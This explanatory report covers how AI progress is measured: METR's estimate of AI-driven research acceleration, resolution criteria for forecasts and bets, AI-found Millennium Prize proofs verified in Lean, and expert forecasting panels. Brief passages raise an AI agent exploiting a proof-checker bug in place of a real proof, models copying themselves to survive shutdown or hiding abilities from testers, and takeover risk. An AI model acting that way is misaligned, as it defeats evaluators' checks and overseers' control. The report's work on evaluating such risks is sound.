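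The conclusion was the same for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

METR based its assessment on benchmark scores, training data and roughly 15 staff interviews gathered at Anthropic over 11 weeks. Most of its team agreed on the doubling, which applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

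| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often do agents finish the work researchers give them? | Is a model's work as good as an employee's? | How much faster are models improving? |
| Choice of tasks | Whatever researchers chose to hand over | Regular work at Epoch | Mostly benchmarks with checkable answers, in the public evidence |
| Standard | Completion without human intervention | Everything expected of an employee | The company's own earlier pace |
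| Result | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | No model met the standard on any task | About double |

### Differences that come from the measurement

Much of the apparent conflict between OpenAI and Epoch comes from who picked the tasks. OpenAI's researchers have no reason to give an agent work they expect it to fail at. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents completed 46% of those, the agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks, before accounting for the quality of the results. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October, so the doubling in the success rate may not be due entirely to improved ability.

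Epoch's selection works in the opposite direction. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test useful, but it also makes the result that "no model met the standard on any task" look worse than it is. Readers judging how much of Epoch's work AI can do should also count the excluded chart-making task.

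Under Epoch's standard, work with a moderate number of flaws also counts as a complete failure. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 82%, but it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about once in 75 attempts. A model can therefore save an employee hours of work and still fail every task.

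METR's figure is of another kind altogether, because it measures a rate of improvement and not a level of ability. A company could double its pace while every agent still needed supervision, provided the agents took over enough of the slow work. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter gives a simple reason why faster coding need not speed up research equally. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding can only double the overall speed. If coding becomes 12 times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

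1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

These figures could therefore all be correct. Agents could complete nearly half of the tasks researchers give them, do whole jobs less well than an employee, and still help a company improve its models twice as fast.

### Disagreements about the facts

Even if everyone measured the same thing, other differences would remain, including over the size of the acceleration. METR's main analysis used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other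 companies' models.

The choice of baseline also affects the result. Anthropic's models improved rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% above the average METR used, a factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. Scores from the next few models should narrow this disagreement, as long as Anthropic shares them with someone outside the company.

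The cause is harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and its team's subjective estimate was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work many times faster. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

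Cotra then assumes that better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, in which case tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Each discovery also tends to be harder than the last, so Cotra settles on a speedup of about ten, close to the 12 in Anthropic's emoji polls.

The match offers limited reassurance. The nine falls to about five if labour accounts for two-thirds of algorithmic progress, and rises to 27 if it accounts for one-third. Nobody can use the polls to determine which is right, since METR itself treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra, who calls the ten "very uncertain", did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

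Experts also disagree about whether the gains extend to open-ended research, as they do about METR's time horizons. Epoch's results suggest that the models still have weak judgment, but Epoch does not build frontier models, and its graphics and reports differ somewhat from the work that would speed up Anthropic. A useful test would be to give the same models real research projects from inside an AI company and have outsiders grade the results by Epoch's standard.

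### From the estimate to a verdict

The geometric midpoint of METR's range of 1.3 to three is almost exactly two, which is Anthropic's threshold, so the estimate gives roughly even odds that progress had passed it.

The day after METR published, Cotra concluded that the threshold had probably already been crossed. In its filing for a stock market listing that same week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Part of the difference comes from the threshold's wording. It covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, and requires only that AI is "plausibly" the cause, so a developer can meet it before anyone has measured a full doubling. Anthropic relied on its expectations in its declaration later in November.

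Many outside experts changed their minds faster than that. Within a week, Mowshowitz (*AI #194*, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo now treated an intelligence explosion in 2027 as a baseline scenario. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "material risk" of AI takeover within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz thought some people had overreacted, partly because they had been too slow to respond to earlier evidence.

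These experts were mostly trusting METR, since Anthropic had redacted the evidence that METR's team found most informative. There are decent reasons for that trust. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and computing credits (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusion did not just confirm its prior views. The team also disclosed that its members were not unanimous.

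Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's worry about helping rivals is a good reason to keep the details from them, but not to limit access to one evaluator. A second team with the same access and confidentiality obligations could make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If both estimates were about two, outsiders would have much better grounds for accepting that figure, and Anthropic wouldn't have to publish anything more.

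## Resolution criteria fixed before the result

A second team inside Anthropic could make the estimate of how fast AI is accelerating research more reliable, but people could still argue about a threshold that depends on whether AI is "plausibly" the cause. Forecasters and people who bet on AI have had to write stricter rules because their questions and bets must eventually be settled. Their resolution criteria state in advance what will count as the event happening, by what date, and who will judge.

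### The parts of a rule

Suppose two security experts disagree about whether AI models will soon be able to break into well-defended company networks. They could turn the disagreement into a question with six parts.

| Part | Invented example | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model that starts with only the network's public address copies a marked file from a protected server | Whether finding a weakness without using it counts |
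| Deadline | The run ends by 31 December 2027 | Whether a success in 2028 vindicates anyone |
| Source | A published report from a government testing institute | Whether a company's own announcement is enough |
| Judge | Three specialists whom both experts accept, by majority | Who interprets an unclear report |
| Borderline cases | A run does not count if a person advises the model after it starts | Whether one small hint matters |
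| Fallback | If the institute stops publishing, the judges commission a test | Whether the question lapses |

Both experts have to accept the resolution criteria before either knows the result. The loser can still complain that the question was poor, but can't complain that the winner picked it after seeing the result.

A good resolution rule specifies which version of a source counts, because sources can change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case of this problem in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts. The organizers had told the experts that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the first figure but only a little over four times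 the later midpoint.

Several of the panel's questions have sensible fallbacks. Company reports should settle what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars provide. If the reports are missing, at least three outside specialists will advise the organizers. Another question depends on a study of how many scientific papers involve AI. If nobody has published a new edition by the end of January 2031, the organizers will repeat the study or pay someone else to do it.

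### Precision against relevance

Rules based on simple measures are the easiest to apply, but those measures are often only loosely related to what people disagree about. The panel's questions vary in how easy they are to resolve. Official statistics will settle the number of jobs in six white-collar occupations, but the number of architects could fall for many reasons besides AI. To determine what share of new drug sales comes from "AI-discovered" drugs, staff will read the companies' reports and consult at least five outside specialists if they can't tell whether a drug qualifies.

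The organizers will decide whether AI progress up to 2030 was "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" by asking the panel in December 2030 which description fits best. That comes close to what a policymaker wants to know, but many of the judges will be the people who made the forecasts. The organizers do not plan to resolve the question of whether AI will matter as much as electricity or the Industrial Revolution, because they consider the answer inherently subjective.

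A precise rule can also be met when the event it was meant to detect hasn't happened. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus (not Gary Marcus, the AI skeptic) and Remmelt chose criteria based on three prominent companies because their revenue is public and verifiable. The bet counts as a crash any outcome that meets at least two of the three criteria. Remmelt put the chance at about a quarter, and Marcus at about 4%. Marcus thought that if he lost, the most likely cause would be something peculiar to one company, such as fraud. He could therefore owe $25,000 and still reasonably deny that the AI market had crashed.

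Resolution criteria can also become outdated. The forecasting site Metaculus has an older question about "weakly general" AI that requires one system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, score 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. These were reasonable choices in 2020, but the Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and few developers now have reason to work on that game. The system must also have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, which is very hard to confirm for a model trained on much of the internet. Such a question could stay open because nobody runs the tests, even if AI systems could pass them.

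A harder Metaculus question has the opposite problem. Among other things, it requires a system to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. AI could take over most office work without meeting that condition.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made on 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The bet was on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They chose tasks closer to what people mean by general intelligence and left more to the judges.

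Two of the tasks are to follow the plots of a new film and a new novel. Others are to write accurate short biographies and legal briefs without invented cases, learn almost any new video game within hours, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

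If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage needs to be at least 91% confident for the bet to make sense. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave him only a 17% chance.

The judges have broad discretion and may take months. For each task, they need only conclude that AI could do it at modest cost, and the terms give $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as an example. This prevents Brundage from losing just because nobody built a system for some task, but it makes the result depend on the judges' opinion of what would have been possible.

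Some terms changed after publication. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, so the bettors narrowed it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to such results with a limited amount of extra reading. They left that limit blank. They suggested testing the AI system on 20 papers from different areas, all of which it must get right.

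The bet is still open. To win, Brundage needs AI to do at least one of the three prize-caliber tasks, even if it can do all seven of the others, so the result may well depend on the vaguest criteria in the list.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was then asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by three given dates, under terms set out by Murphy and colleagues.

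| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Event | AI finds a solution, or people find one and "testify to substantial AI assistance" |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2027, 2030 and 2040 |
| Source | "Credible reports by CMI", the Clay Mathematics Institute |
| Judge | Clay and the Forecasting Research Institute |
| Borderline cases | Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI" |
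| Fallback | None. Without credible reports, the answer is "No" |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) report gives forecasts that 277 experts made between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Their median forecast was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. They disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. For 2040, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%.

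Experts with high forecasts often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The first prediction was much closer, although OpenAI reached that goal before Google DeepMind.

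Many of the low forecasts rested instead on the argument that the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules made the 2027 and 2030 deadlines almost impossible to meet, however good AI became. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a respected refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance before Clay can award the prize. But the panel's criteria call for a report that someone has found a solution and do not mention a prize.

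This makes the low numbers hard to interpret. One expert might have thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a problem by 2027, but answered 5% because Clay would take two years to recognize the solution. Another might have answered 5% because they wrongly thought AI was incapable of such work.

### Applying the rule to two proofs

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI showed that the equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Clay's rules accept either a proof of blow-up or a proof that the flow always stays smooth.

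On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate.

| Requirement | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A listed problem, solved before the end of 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| A report from Clay | After three days: the problem had "apparently been settled" | After two weeks: an announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" |
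| AI's part | About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours | Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument |
| People's part | Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts | Alpöge guided the search |
| Vote by five specialists | Unnecessary if AI found the solution itself | Probably necessary |

Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) is the source for what people did in the Navier–Stokes run. The account of the Riemann proof is Alpöge's own, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

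One solved problem is enough, so either result could produce a "Yes" for all three dates. The main doubt is about the source. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) hedges with "apparently". The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) treats the Riemann announcement as a historic moment, but warns that the path to rigorous human understanding will be arduous. Neither statement credits AI with a solution, and someone who wanted a "No" could argue that Clay was only describing other people's announcements.

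"Yes" is still the better reading, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. The criteria don't require general acceptance, and the testimony about AI's help should come from the people who found the proof, as it did from Alpöge.

The five specialists could find their part harder. They would easily agree that Claude's contribution was important, but they would have to speculate about whether anyone could have produced it without AI. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years, which is good evidence that nobody was about to succeed. A strict specialist could reply that Alpöge, having come so far, might have found the missing step in another year or two.

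A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 scores 0.81 if the organizers read two short notices on Clay's website as a "Yes", and 0.01 if they read them as a "No". The organizers could have removed most of this risk by adding one line to the criteria, such as one accepting a computer-checked proof if Clay's position was unclear.

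### What computers settled in a day

The correctness of the Riemann proof was the easiest part to agree on, although the proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Hales already lists the September Navier–Stokes result among the theorems with such a proof.

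Eight days before Alpöge's release, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean had published four tests for AI-written proofs, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof had passed all four. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

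| Test | What it guards against | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | A proof of something subtly different | Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Broken or missing steps | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A switched statement | Two independent tools found an exact match |
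| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checking program | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

Much of the checking took only hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. An independent checker accepted the whole proof about two and a half hours later, after running for 28 minutes.

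Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, whose model had helped find the proof. In a dispute over a risk report, that would be a serious conflict of interest. It mattered little here because anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks without Anthropic's tools or permission, and many people did.

The software that checks proofs also had to be reliable. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in the small program at the heart of Lean that approves proofs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unprompted, but built a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. This checker had only just become available when the Riemann proof arrived. The one-day verdict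 therefore relied on months of earlier work by people who did not know which proof they would judge.

A computer can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, so a person has to notice the mistake.

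The danger is greater for newer subjects. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which have theorems with accompanying Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Another company, Axiom, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

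The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because experts had agreed on its formal statement before there was a proof to judge. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has no such statement, and the company redefined it twice in 2026.

### Credit, guidance and understanding

The proof's correctness did not settle who deserved credit for it. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof checker cannot resolve this dispute, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

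Clay's rules may not settle it either. Clay gives special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, but Buckmaster's were unpublished. Clay can withhold a prize if it cannot decide who deserves it, and need not explain its decision. Records of its deliberations normally stay private for 50 years. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, although nobody applies for one under the rules.

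Clay calls its process "deliberately unhurried" and has defended that pace since the Riemann proof appeared. That pace is reasonable for a prize for historic achievement, since paying the money in 2029 would do little harm. But if a government waited two years for general acceptance of a finding about a dangerous model, several generations of newer models could appear in the meantime.

How much people guided the AI could also matter to the judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet. The Navier–Stokes run involved little expert guidance, but Daily Baltic gives an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, ten times the bet's example of a modest computing cost. Alpöge's guidance makes it harder to claim that the Riemann proof involved "little or no" human help. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, since there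 is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

The widest disagreement was over what the results meant. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI systems can now solve major open problems in many fields, but the signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying. The signatories fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could damage that process.

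Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections would not hold up over time. Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. Nguyen thinks it may take many people to interpret what AI systems produce, and doesn't see that as a defect. No single mathematician can fully absorb the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups either.

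Nguyen and the medalists therefore agree about what AI can do and what mathematics is for, but disagree about whether proofs like these will lead to understanding, which the proofs alone can't show. The declaration took about a week, and Terence Tao, one of the signatories, regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. By mid-September it had more than 7,000 signatures, but that number doesn't show how many mathematicians disagree.

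Meeting a criterion may also provide little evidence about danger. The forecasts of the skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 imply that they could all accept the Riemann proof and still disagree about catastrophe about as much as before.

### Dangerous capabilities that leave checkable evidence

A proof is unusually good evidence of what an AI system can do, because outsiders can check it without access to the system, and checking is far easier than finding. Some dangerous abilities share these features. It takes a while to find the prime factors of 8,051 by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Some common encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring much larger numbers. If a model factored a key still in use, the factors would prove that the key could be broken, whether by the model or by someone else.

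| Capability | Evidence outsiders could check | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an encryption key | The factors of the key | The cost, and how much people helped |
| Exploiting unknown software flaws | An attack that works on an isolated copy of the software | Whether it would work on a network with active defenders |
| Copying itself to another computer | A working copy inside a test environment | Whether the copy could survive a determined attempt to shut it down |
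| Improving AI systems | A training method that gets the same results with less computing power | Whether researchers would soon have found it anyway |
| Hiding abilities from testers | A later test that brings out the hidden ability | Whether the model hid it or the first test was poor |
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | None that anyone could safely produce | Nearly everything |

Software attacks are probably the most promising case. Unlike a proof, a working attack is dangerous to publish, so the finder can first publish a digital fingerprint of the code, a short string that in practice only that exact code will produce. The finder then gives the code to the software's maker and a few trusted testers, who confirm that it works. Once the maker has fixed the flaw, the finder releases the code, and anyone can compute its fingerprint to confirm that the attack existed when the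 fingerprint was published.

Biological weapons are at the other extreme. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory work, but they then have to argue about how far the result applies to making a weapon. More computing power or better checking software would not remove that step.

Even where checkable evidence exists, it can only confirm that a model has an ability, not rule it out. A working attack proves the ability, but the lack of one may just mean that nobody tried hard enough. Developers would still need the "cannot rule out" rule for models that have produced nothing alarming.

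A finished attack also doesn't show whether a person suggested the decisive step. The same uncertainty surrounds Claude's part in the Riemann proof. If a threshold concerns what a model can do without help, the judges will also need a complete record of the run. Before the run begins, the developer and the judges should agree on who keeps that record and who may read it.

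## Repeated expert forecasts and their accuracy

When no safe demonstration can settle a dispute, as with biological weapons, officials may still want to know what informed people expect. A standing panel of forecasters can tell them without its members agreeing. The members separately answer the same precisely worded questions, and the organizers publish the median answer and the spread. A dissenter can't delay the result or soften its wording, but their answer widens the spread. After a surprising model release, the organizers can ask again and have new answers within weeks.

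### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy institutes, choosing people policymakers would be likely to consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute ran nine surveys in roughly the first year and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts typically spend 44 minutes on a survey and superforecasters 90. They explain their reasoning, and their pay depends partly on their accuracy.

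For most quantities, each member gives a central estimate and a lower and an upper figure, with a 25% chance that the truth falls below the lower one and a 25% chance that it falls above the upper one. The headline result is usually the median of the central estimates. The organizers also combine the experts' full ranges into a "pooled distribution", whose spread has two sources:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

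Suppose one expert expects an AI system to score 30% on a test and another expects 70%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's variance is 10², or 100. Each estimate is 20 points from the average, so the variance between the experts is 20², or 400. Disagreement therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance. If each expert had a standard deviation of 20 points instead, disagreement would account for half.

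Across the panel's questions, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. This split could help a government decide what to do next. If experts are sure of conflicting answers, bringing them together to find out why may help. If they are all unsure, they probably need new evidence.

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the main results on 2 June. If time horizons double every four months, a figure from the first day would have been too low by a factor of about 1.3 at publication, which is a small error compared with that of an annual report.

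### One question asked twice

In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Members spread their probabilities over a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question nine months later. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

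| Average expected level | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, mainly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Both groups' forecasts moved further from the public's. More experts also agreed on the most likely level, with the share choosing level 8 rising from 38% to 53%.

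Individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of this change is probably noise, since few people have a settled opinion on whether AI will resemble electricity or agriculture. Asking a few participants again after a week would show how much of the change is noise.

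It is also unclear whether the convergence reflects new evidence. The institute publishes each wave's results, so superforecasters could have seen the experts' answers and moved toward them. The groups converged on the question that the organizers do not plan to resolve, so nobody will score their answers. Repeating a question with a measurable answer would show whether the groups were moving closer to the truth as well as to each other.

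### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has older forecasts that it can score. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the institute's tournament between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

The Brier score is the squared gap already applied to the Millennium Prize forecast, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

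Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters can expect the best (lowest) score when they report the probability they actually believe. For example, a person who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 20%, 0.18 by saying 5%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. The Brier scores below are calculated by treating these probabilities as yes-or-no forecasts.

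| Result | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

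For MATH, the experts' score is (0.214 − 1)², or 0.62, and the superforecasters' is (0.093 − 1)², or 0.82. Both groups would have scored better on all four questions by answering 50%.

A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events given a 9% chance should happen about one time in 11. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

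### Why experts and superforecasters tied

Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Experts were more accurate on AI, but this advantage disappeared overall partly because they were less accurate on climate technology, where forecasts erred in the opposite direction from those on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also made larger errors in forecasting how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

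In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them look better informed about AI and worse informed about climate technology. AI experts may have known something that superforecasters missed in 2022, or people may expect faster progress in the technology they work on. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right, so a government should be wary of always preferring one group's forecasts.

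Individual forecasters from both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not outperform the trend. Panel organizers could therefore show members the trend first and ask those whose forecasts depart from it to explain why.

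Forecasters who were more accurate in the short term did not differ consistently from less accurate ones in their views about long-term dangers. Short-term accuracy therefore can't settle a dispute like the one between the skeptics and the concerned participants of 2023. The institute expects the tournament's next large set of questions to resolve in 2030, when it can test longer-term forecasts.

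### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has also underestimated AI progress. In its fourth wave, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

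The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but a threshold shouldn't depend on so few problems, because each one adds almost seven percentage points to the score.

In the eighth wave, the institute asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

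The experts' median forecast almost exactly matched the average pace since 2019, a doubling every seven months, which would turn 1.5 hours into 3.4 over the roughly eight months from late April to December. The faster pace of the previous two years, a doubling every four months, would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may or may not have done this calculation themselves.

Experts expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. By the earlier rough estimate from METR's figures for 50% success, AI systems had already reached it by November 2026.

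Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar result when scoring a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. But people who always predict rapid progress will look accurate during a period of rapid progress. The company leaders' record would be more convincing if they had also correctly predicted a slowdown.

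In another case, a question was too narrow to cover what officials cared about. In the ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic came two days later but did not count, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because the models were already public. The forecast wasn't wrong, but an official who read it as the chance of any such intervention would have been badly prepared.

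### A biological threshold that models had already met

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* came closest to asking experts to set a capability threshold. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that risk would change if AI systems gained certain abilities.

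| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with better protection against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

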